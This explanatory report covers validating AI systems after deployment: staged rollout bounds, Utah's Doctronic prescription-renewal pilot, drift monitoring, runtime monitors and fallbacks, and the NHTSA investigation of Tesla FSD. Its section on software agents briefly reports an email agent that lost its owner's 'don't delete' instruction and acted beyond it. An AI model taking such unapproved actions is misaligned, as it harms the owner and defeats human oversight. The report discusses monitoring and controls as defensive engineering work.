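Developers can rarely prove before deployment that a self-driving car is safe enough, so they run it on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this practice is sound. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the confidence that engineers can justify beforehand and assumes the worst about everything else. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises the three researchers' view that expanding in stages is inevitable, and that the risk during each stage can still be limited.

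In a simplified example, engineers are 90% confident, based on design reviews and tests, that a delivery robot has no fault that could make it hit someone. They know nothing about how often it would hit someone if it had such a fault. The robot then completes 1,000 trips without a collision, and the company wants to know the risk of a collision in the next 1,000.

If a faulty robot hit people often, it would probably have done so already. If it did so extremely rarely, it would probably get through the next 1,000 trips too. The worst case lies in between, at about one collision per 1,400 trips. A robot with that fault has a 49% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips safely, so the probability that the robot is faulty falls from 10% to:

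(0.10 × 0.49) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.49) ≈ 5.1%

A faulty robot would then have a 51% chance of hitting someone in the next 1,000 trips. The overall risk is 5.1% × 51%, or about 2.6%, and no other failure rate gives a higher figure. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the risk for shorter and longer stages.

| Further trips after 1,000 safe ones | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|
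| 100 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% |

The company can therefore choose how far to expand based on how much risk it will accept. The 3/n bound alone would be much less useful, since it allows a failure rate of 0.3% per trip, or about three collisions in the next 1,000 trips.

The result depends heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. If they were only 50% confident that the robot had no dangerous fault, the limit for the next 1,000 trips would be 17%. No one can check such a confidence figure directly, and engineers have an incentive to be optimistic.

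The calculation also assumes that a faulty robot is equally likely to fail on old and new trips. If the next 1,000 trips are in an icy district, the first 1,000 may provide almost no evidence about them. The engineers then have to start again with whatever confidence they can justify in the robot's safety on ice. A software update raises the same difficulty, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work by Strigini and others on how much a system's operation before a change should count after it.

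### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah launched the first US pilot meant to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a physician. Patients use a chatbot made by Doctronic. It confirms their identity, checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It can then approve the renewal or pass the case to a physician.

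The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases and waives certain state rules for 12 months. Doctronic's system may renew prescriptions for 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. A state memo also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

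| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The company described a stricter first phase, in which physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). The contract lists nine drug classes. If those are the categories, physicians would review 2,250 renewals under the company's plan.

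The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. Five of the 192 medicines prevent blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of them. Six renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 39% for that class, whereas 250 would lower that limit to 1.2%.

The contract also names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach before the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), requires "consistent safety" in phase one, also without a number. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason but has no stated rule for when to do so.

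Evidence from before the launch came from a different task. Doctronic's own researchers had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, where the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

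On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it started and argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving each renewal. It also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch.

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that doctors often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states may issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Going without medicine also harms patients. But the memo concedes that missing health records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It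 recommends that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The same memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed asking about bleeding before every renewal and requiring regular physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results. These precautions are sensible, but requiring laboratory results seems inconsistent with the statement that the list already excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

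Results from the pilot's first five months appeared in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found 31% of these referrals too cautious.

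Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases. This figure probably overstates the system's performance, because the second physician apparently did not recheck renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about bleeding, they could easily miss the problem too. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly writes that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

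Liability terms have changed during the pilot. Doctronic told Nolan that it had a malpractice insurance policy covering the AI, but its terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated liability terms, the removal of one drug and the start of an independent evaluation among the improvements. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the lack of any plan for such an evaluation.

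Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. The reviewed cases therefore could not show how the system would perform autonomously, without physicians catching its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. The agreement took effect on 24 October 2025, and the pilot needed an extension to continue beyond its first 12 months.

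### Changes approved in advance

A developer may change a system even if it stays in the same clinic. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every few months could therefore need to make repeated submissions. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

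FDA guidance from December 2024 asks makers to describe each planned change, set out a protocol for making it, and assess the risks and benefits of each change and of all of them together. The protocol covers which data to use, how to retrain the model, which tests it must pass and how users will learn about the update.

Suppose the manufacturer of the diabetic eye test, which is authorised for one camera, wants to add a second. Under such a plan, it could commit to photographing 800 patients with both cameras and releasing the update only if sensitivity exceeds 85% and specificity exceeds 82.5% on the new one. If the software meets both targets, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions and releases the update. If sensitivity is only 83%, the manufacturer cannot lower the target and still rely on the plan.

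Changes that the plan does not describe, and any changes to the device's intended use, follow the normal rules and may require a new submission. For example, the manufacturer could not add glaucoma detection under a plan that covers only a new camera, and extending the test from adults to children would normally also need a separate review.

The FDA reviews the test in advance and does not have to examine the results before each release, so a careless or dishonest maker could release a worse version. A fixed test set may also become outdated as patients change. Still, these plans include the numerical thresholds that the Utah contract lacks. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought FDA permission, and the agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbot. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which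 a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. **Drift** is distribution shift that develops during use. A deployer can look for it in the inputs, which are available immediately, or in the outcomes, which matter more but often arrive late.

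The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of change in the inputs. The deployer divides a variable into bands and compares each band's share in the reference data with its share now:

PSI = sum over bands of (share now − reference share) × ln(share now ÷ reference share)

Suppose a renewal service compares this month's patients with those whose renewals physicians reviewed at the start. The figures are invented.

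| Age | Reviewed patients | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 25% | −0.15 × ln(0.625) = 0.071 |
| 40–64 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |

The total is about 0.15, which is a moderate change by a common rule of thumb that treats a PSI below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. The service should therefore check how well the system handles older patients, who tend to take more medicines that could interact.

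The rule of thumb is unreliable for small samples. With ten bands and only 50 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. The index also treats variables separately, so it can miss a new combination of age and illness. Like any measure of inputs alone, it misses changes in the correct answer, such as when researchers discover that two drugs interact dangerously.

The deployer has to compare outcomes to catch that kind of change, but recent outcomes are incomplete. Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals a month, and 2% lead to a problem within 90 days. After three months, about 30 problems will have appeared among 3,000 renewals. The apparent rate is 1%, half the true rate, because many of the problems among recent patients have not yet appeared. The service should compare only groups it has followed for the full 90 days.

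Waiting that long leaves a bad update in use for months, so the deployer needs faster signals. Experts can review a random sample each week, and staff can count complaints, reversed decisions and cases that pharmacists send back. The deployer also has to find out what happened to patients whose renewals the system refused.

Many organisations have no settled method for extending, rechecking or withdrawing use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and describes best practices, tested methods and common terminology as still at an early stage. Practitioners have trouble detecting drift, combining logs from different parts of a system and seeing how people and AI influence each other over time. Companies also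 share too little information about data, components and incidents, so deployers are unsure what to look for.

Rao and colleagues list some basic questions as unsettled, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how much of the monitoring to automate. Their document collects experts' views and does not measure how common each gap is. A system can remain accurate while its service becomes unreliable, its users stop understanding it or attackers break in, so the researchers put monitoring for each of these problems in its own category.

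### Changes that should reopen an assessment

A deployer can identify some changes before they cause any drift and list them in advance. A new site, new users, an updated model, new tools or permissions, or a much larger scale should normally trigger a reassessment. Moving a software agent from test data to live data can involve all five changes on the same day. Summer Yue made this kind of move when she connected OpenClaw to her real inbox.

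Suppose a shop has tested a refund agent on 500 invented requests and now wants to connect it to its customer database.

| Change | What is different with live data | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New site | Real records contain duplicates and missing fields | Results on a copy of the live database |
| New users | Some customers write unclearly and some attempt fraud | Staff review of real requests, with known frauds added |
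| Model update | The supplier has replaced the language model since the tests | The original 500 cases, compared one by one |
| New tools or permissions | The refund command now moves money | Spending limits, and whether staff can reverse a refund |
| Greater scale | The agent handles 5,000 requests a day | The number of errors staff can find and correct each day |

Handling more refunds means more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. An agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong makes two or three mistakes in the whole test, but 25 a day in live use. The shop should also ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, because otherwise the model may change without the shop knowing.

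The shop can make most of these changes separately. It first runs the agent on a copy of the live data, where the agent can only propose refunds. Next, staff approve each real refund. The agent then issues refunds of up to $20 by itself for a few hundred customers a day. The shop raises the number of customers and the refund limit at different times.

To decide when the agent should lose its autonomy, the shop might have staff check 200 random refunds a week and require approval for every refund again if more than three of the 200 are wrong. If the agent's error rate stays at 0.5%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has about an 85% chance of catching the change in the first week. A stricter rule would catch problems sooner but interrupt a good agent more often, and staff who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore them.

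## How a running system detects that it has left its permitted conditions

A weekly check of 200 refunds can expose a failing agent within days, but a car that drives into fog must respond within seconds. A system that has to respond this quickly needs a **runtime monitor**, which checks during operation whether the system is still within its permitted domain. It also needs a **fallback** for when it has to stop normal operation, such as pulling over, declining to answer or handing over to a person.

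### From the first sign of fog to a safe stop

Enforcing a limit takes four steps. The monitor senses a condition, compares it with the limit and decides whether to act. If it does, the fallback must reach a safe state in the time left.

Any of these steps can fail. The delivery robot described earlier senses air temperature, so it misses ice on a shaded pavement. If a car relies on cameras alone, a camera dazzled by the sun may be its only means of detecting the glare. The comparison gives the wrong result if the limit is out of date, for example when the city has closed a crossing that is still on the robot's map.

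Single sensor readings are often wrong, so developers may make the monitor wait for several consecutive readings beyond the limit before it responds, which delays detection. They may also set a stricter limit for restarting than for stopping. For example, a robot that stops when rain exceeds 4 mm per hour might resume only after ten minutes below 3 mm per hour. If it used 4 mm for both, it could stop and start every few seconds in rain close to that limit.

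The fallback can fail even when the first three steps work. Waymo, for instance, recalled cars that detected water on flooded roads but did not respond safely.

At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres a second. Suppose that after the car enters fog, its monitor takes one second to detect the fog and another to confirm it, and the driver then takes four seconds to look up and brake. The car would travel 180 metres before it started to slow down and another 75 metres while braking hard, 255 metres in all. The warning would therefore come too late to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle in the first 255 metres of fog. If the car braked by itself as soon as it had confirmed the fog, it would stop after 135 metres. At half the speed, it would stop after about 109 metres even if it had to wait for the driver to brake.

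### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check:

- **External conditions.** The monitor compares facts such as location, weather and speed with the written operational design domain. Engineers can verify its rules, but it misses failures that happen within the limits.
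- **Inputs.** The monitor checks whether an input, such as a photograph, resembles the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- **Outputs.** The monitor looks for signs of error in the model's answer or its internal activity. A detected runway that jumps sideways between two video frames is one such sign.

The second and third checks can disagree, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

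Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, including whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The written domain also excluded fog and rain, but the monitor did not check for them because the image data contained no weather information. The second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared activity in the network's last layer with the activity recorded during correct detections.

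The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. Each figure below is a percentage of all images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| External conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Outputs | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, and each caught many that the others missed. But they also rejected about 41% of all images, most of which would have given correct results. Among the images they accepted, 17.7% still gave wrong results, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The input monitor was hardly better than chance, since it rejected 20% of the errors and 19% of the correct results. The output monitor rejected 20% of the errors but only 8% of the correct results.

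These figures slightly understate the first monitor's performance, because they count a rejection as a mistake whenever the network would have been right, even if the aircraft was outside the permitted conditions. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

The researchers then damaged the images artificially. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the input monitor caught nearly all of these errors but rejected 95% of all images. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the input monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the output monitor caught errors on only 5%. Noise that disrupts a network can also disrupt a monitor that relies on the network's activity.

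### The energy score and the choice of threshold

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs calculate a single number and reject the input if that number passes a threshold. One well-known example is the energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. If a classifier gives its K possible answers the scores f₁ to f_K, the simplest version is:

energy = −ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one high score, which makes the energy low. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. A classifier with two possible answers gives 99.97% confidence whether their scores are 10 and 2 or 3 and −5, because the gap is 8 in both cases. The energies are about −10 and −3, so a detector that rejects anything above −6 accepts the first input and rejects the second.

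The energy score does not solve the problem that Hein and colleagues proved exists for inputs very far from the training data. If the highest class score keeps growing as an input moves away from that data, the energy keeps falling and the detector classifies the input as familiar.

The developer also has to choose the threshold. In the invented example below, a detector examines 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.955, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

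| Threshold | Unfamiliar images caught | Unfamiliar images missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 94 | 6 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 64 | 36 | 198 | 24% |
| Loose | 32 | 68 | 20 | 62% |

The strict threshold may suit a system whose operator can dismiss alarms quickly, but even at 10 seconds each, the alarms would take almost six hours a day. The operator would also learn that 19 out of 20 are false. The loose threshold produces believable alarms but misses two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

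A developer can measure false alarms before release by running the detector on familiar images. Measuring misses is harder because it requires examples of the unfamiliar images the system will encounter later.

### Why no detector works everywhere

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 proof that no algorithm can learn such detection in general. The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples and must then recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, given more and more examples, approaches the performance of the best possible detector of its type for every mix of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

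When familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, training on familiar data alone may not be enough to determine which readings a detector should reject. For example, two factories might train detectors with the same algorithm on identical sensor readings, from 0 to 10, all from familiar parts. Later, most readings above 8 in the first factory come from an unknown type of part, so the best detector there rejects them. In the second factory, most readings below 2 come from an unknown type, so the best detector there rejects those. Because the training data were identical, both factories have the same detector, which cannot be the best one for both. More training data would not help, because they would contain only familiar parts.

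Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for some cases where the data do not overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard type, detection is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition because they have a limited number of pixels and colours. But there are so many possible photographs that we can conclude little about a real training set from a guarantee about ever larger ones.

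Despite this proof, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training images. They conclude that developers should design detectors for particular situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. In standard learning theory, such a definition lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, so a developer may not know when there are enough.

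Other critics doubt that these detectors measure the right thing. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to whether a model will make a mistake, and the runway results support them. In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues objected that many popular detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Some measure the model's uncertainty instead, which can be high for an ordinary blurred photograph and low for an object the model has never seen. A deployer should therefore ask how many of the model's errors a detector caught in conditions like the deployer's, because a high score for telling two public image collections apart does not show this.

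### Abstention and conformal prediction

A system that gives advice can often fall back on **abstention**, declining to answer and passing the case to a person. It needs a rule for when to abstain. A fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, is a poor rule if the model is badly calibrated. **Conformal prediction** instead derives the rule from the model's past results.

The developer collects cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, called calibration cases, and gives each one a strangeness score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th. In general, with n cases and an accepted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

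If the 90th score is 0.8, the system lists every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For an eye photograph that the model gives a 70% probability of being healthy, 25% of showing mild disease and 5% of showing severe disease, the list is "healthy" and "mild disease". The system might answer by itself when the list contains one answer and abstain otherwise.

The list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists.

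The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the calibration cases. If a clinic takes its photographs in a darker room, 30% of the scores might exceed 0.8. The lists would then contain the correct answer only 70% of the time, but the system would still report 90%. Developers can reweight the calibration cases to match the new ones, but this has the same weaknesses as reweighting test results.

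Even under the right conditions, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose the system answers 60 cases out of 100 by itself and abstains on the other 40. If all 10 lists without the correct answer are among those 60, 17% of the system's answers are wrong. The developer therefore has to measure the error rate on the answered cases separately, and for each important group of patients.

### Screening in Thai clinics

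Abstention also burdens the people whose cases a system rejects. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied this in a 2020 paper on 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses used the company's AI system to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. Nurses had previously sent photographs to eye specialists and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, whereas the AI system could give one within minutes.

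To avoid wrong results, the system rejected photographs that were not clear enough. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. In the US trial of the IDx-DR eye test, which used a different camera and procedure, the software could give a result for about 96% of patients.

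When the system rejected an image, the rule was to refer the patient to an eye specialist, which could mean a trip to another hospital on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see that the eye in a slightly blurred photograph looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared it would cause the patients needless trouble. The system also had to upload each image, so a slow internet connection added to the delays.

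A strict limit was reasonable, because a system that guesses from a bad photograph may tell someone with the disease that they are healthy. The fallback was the weaker part of the design. Google later changed the study's procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This kept the quality limit but made it much less burdensome. A trial at one clinic that counted rejections and tracked what happened to those patients could have revealed the problem before the system reached other clinics.

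### A simpler controller takes over

A moving machine needs continuous control, so its software cannot simply withhold an answer. In **runtime assurance**, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a more capable but less predictable one is about to cause danger. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines the two controllers with a switch that selects which one is in control. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example because its newer flight controls had a backup based on those of the older 747.

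The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For the delivery robot, the simple controller might only brake. At 6 km/h, the robot travels up to 0.17 metres between checks if the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, and another 0.33 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If it then needs 0.7 metres to stop, the switch has to trigger when a person is 1.2 metres away. As long as the distance sensor works, the robot will then stop before hitting a stationary person, whatever mistakes the neural network that plans the route makes.

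Engineers can therefore verify a few simple parts and leave the neural network unverified. But the result still depends on physical facts such as the robot's braking distance. When the grocery company loaded the robot with crates of drinks, that distance rose to 1.05 metres. The switch would now have to trigger at 1.55 metres, but the safety case assumes only that the robot detects people at 1.5 metres.

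The design works best if the switch does not depend on the component it guards against. If the robot detects people only with its neural network, and the network misses someone lying on the pavement, the switch will not trigger. A separate laser scanner would help. The design also requires a simple action that is nearly always safe. Braking is usually safe for a slow robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may cause a crash. A landing aircraft can abandon its approach and try again, but the runway monitors rejected images too often for it to do so every time.

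### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver as its fallback. If the cameras cannot see the road properly, the software has to detect this and warn the driver in time to respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether it does. The investigation, EA26002, opened on 18 March 2026 and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It follows a preliminary inquiry that opened in October 2024 after four crashes and covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

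NHTSA has now linked nine crashes to the problem, including one in November 2023 that killed a person. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In crashes NHTSA learned of through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are preliminary, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

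Tesla started moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. It began work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

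The crash count does not show how often the warning fails, because that also depends on how often FSD met fog or glare and warned the driver in time. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for figures including how many cases of poor visibility the software detected, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised. It also asks about the delays described in the fog example, which are how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, to alert the driver and to disengage.

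In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, NHTSA also asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver looking out of a side window will hear a chime but may not see a yellow message. Frequent false alarms can be a good reason to soften an alert, but Tesla's reasons are not public.

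NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It asked Tesla to comment on 15 public statements, including a post by chief executive Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In earlier correspondence, NHTSA had objected that Tesla's system recommended that drivers switch it on when they might be unable to supervise it continuously. Tired drivers may want the help most, but they are also the least reliable fallback. Newsday reported in March that Musk was preparing to launch a model without a steering wheel or pedals. A warning would be useless in such a car because the person inside could not take over.

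Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer one question about changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. That answer matters because a detector threshold that produces fewer false alarms may also miss more real cases. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). The investigation still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall so far.

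### Limits for software agents

Many limits are easier to enforce on software agents than on self-driving cars, if the enforcement happens outside the language model. Software agents don't face physical conditions such as fog, and the programs around them can record exactly what they do.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "don't delete anything until I approve", relies on the model to retain it, identify the actions it covers and refrain from them. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost such an instruction when the software summarised the conversation. A longer or more emphatic instruction could have been lost the same way, because it would have been part of the same text.

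An access permission works differently because the mail server enforces it. Gmail, for example, lets the owner give a program read-only access, or access that allows changes but doesn't let the program bypass the bin and delete messages permanently. The server refuses any delete command from an agent with read-only access, whatever the conversation contains. With that access, the agent in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues would have deleted nothing, even after compaction.

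Permissions are usually coarse, though. An agent that may not delete anything cannot finish tidying an inbox, and no standard permission covers "only newsletters older than a year". An **approval gate**, a separate program that holds each risky action until a person confirms it, can handle finer distinctions. The gate should show exactly which messages the agent will move, not the agent's own description of them, which may be wrong. The gate also depends on the person's attention, and the low detection rate in Anthropic's trial suggests keeping requests few and reserving them for actions that are hard to reverse.

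An **undo window** lets an action go ahead but keeps it reversible for a set time. The mail program might keep deleted messages for 30 days or hold outgoing ones for an hour. The window has to be longer than the owner takes to notice a mistake. A ten-second delay before sending helps someone who has just pressed the button, but not the owner of an agent that works overnight. The number of actions also matters, because at the 20 changes a minute allowed in the sample domain for an email agent, an owner who checks once an hour could find 1,200 changes to review.

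None of these controls can by itself detect that the agent has left its validated domain. A read-only agent can still write a poor summary of an inbox ten times larger than any it was tested on. The deployer can add a check on external conditions, such as a program that counts the messages and checks the log for compaction. If the inbox exceeds the size limit or the log shows compaction, the program can withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and notify the owner. The agent can still read mail and suggest changes, which is less convenient for the owner but prevents the agent from deleting anything.

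## What laws and official standards require before and after deployment

No law required Summer Yue to count her messages or add a permission check before they could be moved to the bin. Developers and deployers in some sectors do have to take comparable precautions, and five sets of rules show how much these duties vary.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for sensitive decisions, such as those about hiring and public benefits, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A UN regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to get approval for cars that drive themselves. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for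 decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks on their statistical models. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves.

| Rules | Who states the domain | Who tests for local conditions | If the use changes | Who checks | Penalty |
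|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Provider, for the intended setting | The deployer may become the provider | Often the provider itself, later national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| UN driving regulation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The approval has to cover the change | National approval authority | Refusal or loss of approval |
| OMB M-25-21 | Agency | Agency | Agency reassesses the system | Independent reviewer in the agency | Agency must stop using the system |
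| US bank guidance | Bank | Bank or an outside party | Bank considers further analysis | Bank's own experts, then supervisors | None for ignoring the guidance alone |
| Directive 3000.09 | Military sponsor of the weapon | The department's testers | New tests, and a new review if the change is large | Senior defence officials | Refusal of approval |

The rules differ most on local testing. A US agency must test high-impact AI for its own use, even if a vendor built it, whereas a European deployer can mostly rely on the provider's tests. The penalties also differ widely. A European company may face a large fine, but under the two US government rules, the department that wants the system also decides whether it passes.

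### Which EU duties apply now

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

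The amendment also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules, which should also apply by August 2028.

Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that releases a system in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would apply if it released the same system a month later.

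Other parts of the Act are already in force. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* dates the first bans on particular uses of AI to February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models to August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A European hospital still has to follow medical device law, but for now the AI Act does not require it to use a diagnostic tool according to its instructions.

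### What the high-risk duties require

Suppose a city buys software that assesses whether people qualify for housing benefit. This is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider would have to identify the risks of using the software as intended and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It would have to test the software before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and keep reviewing the risks while cities use it. The software's data would have to reflect the places and circumstances in which cities are meant to use it.

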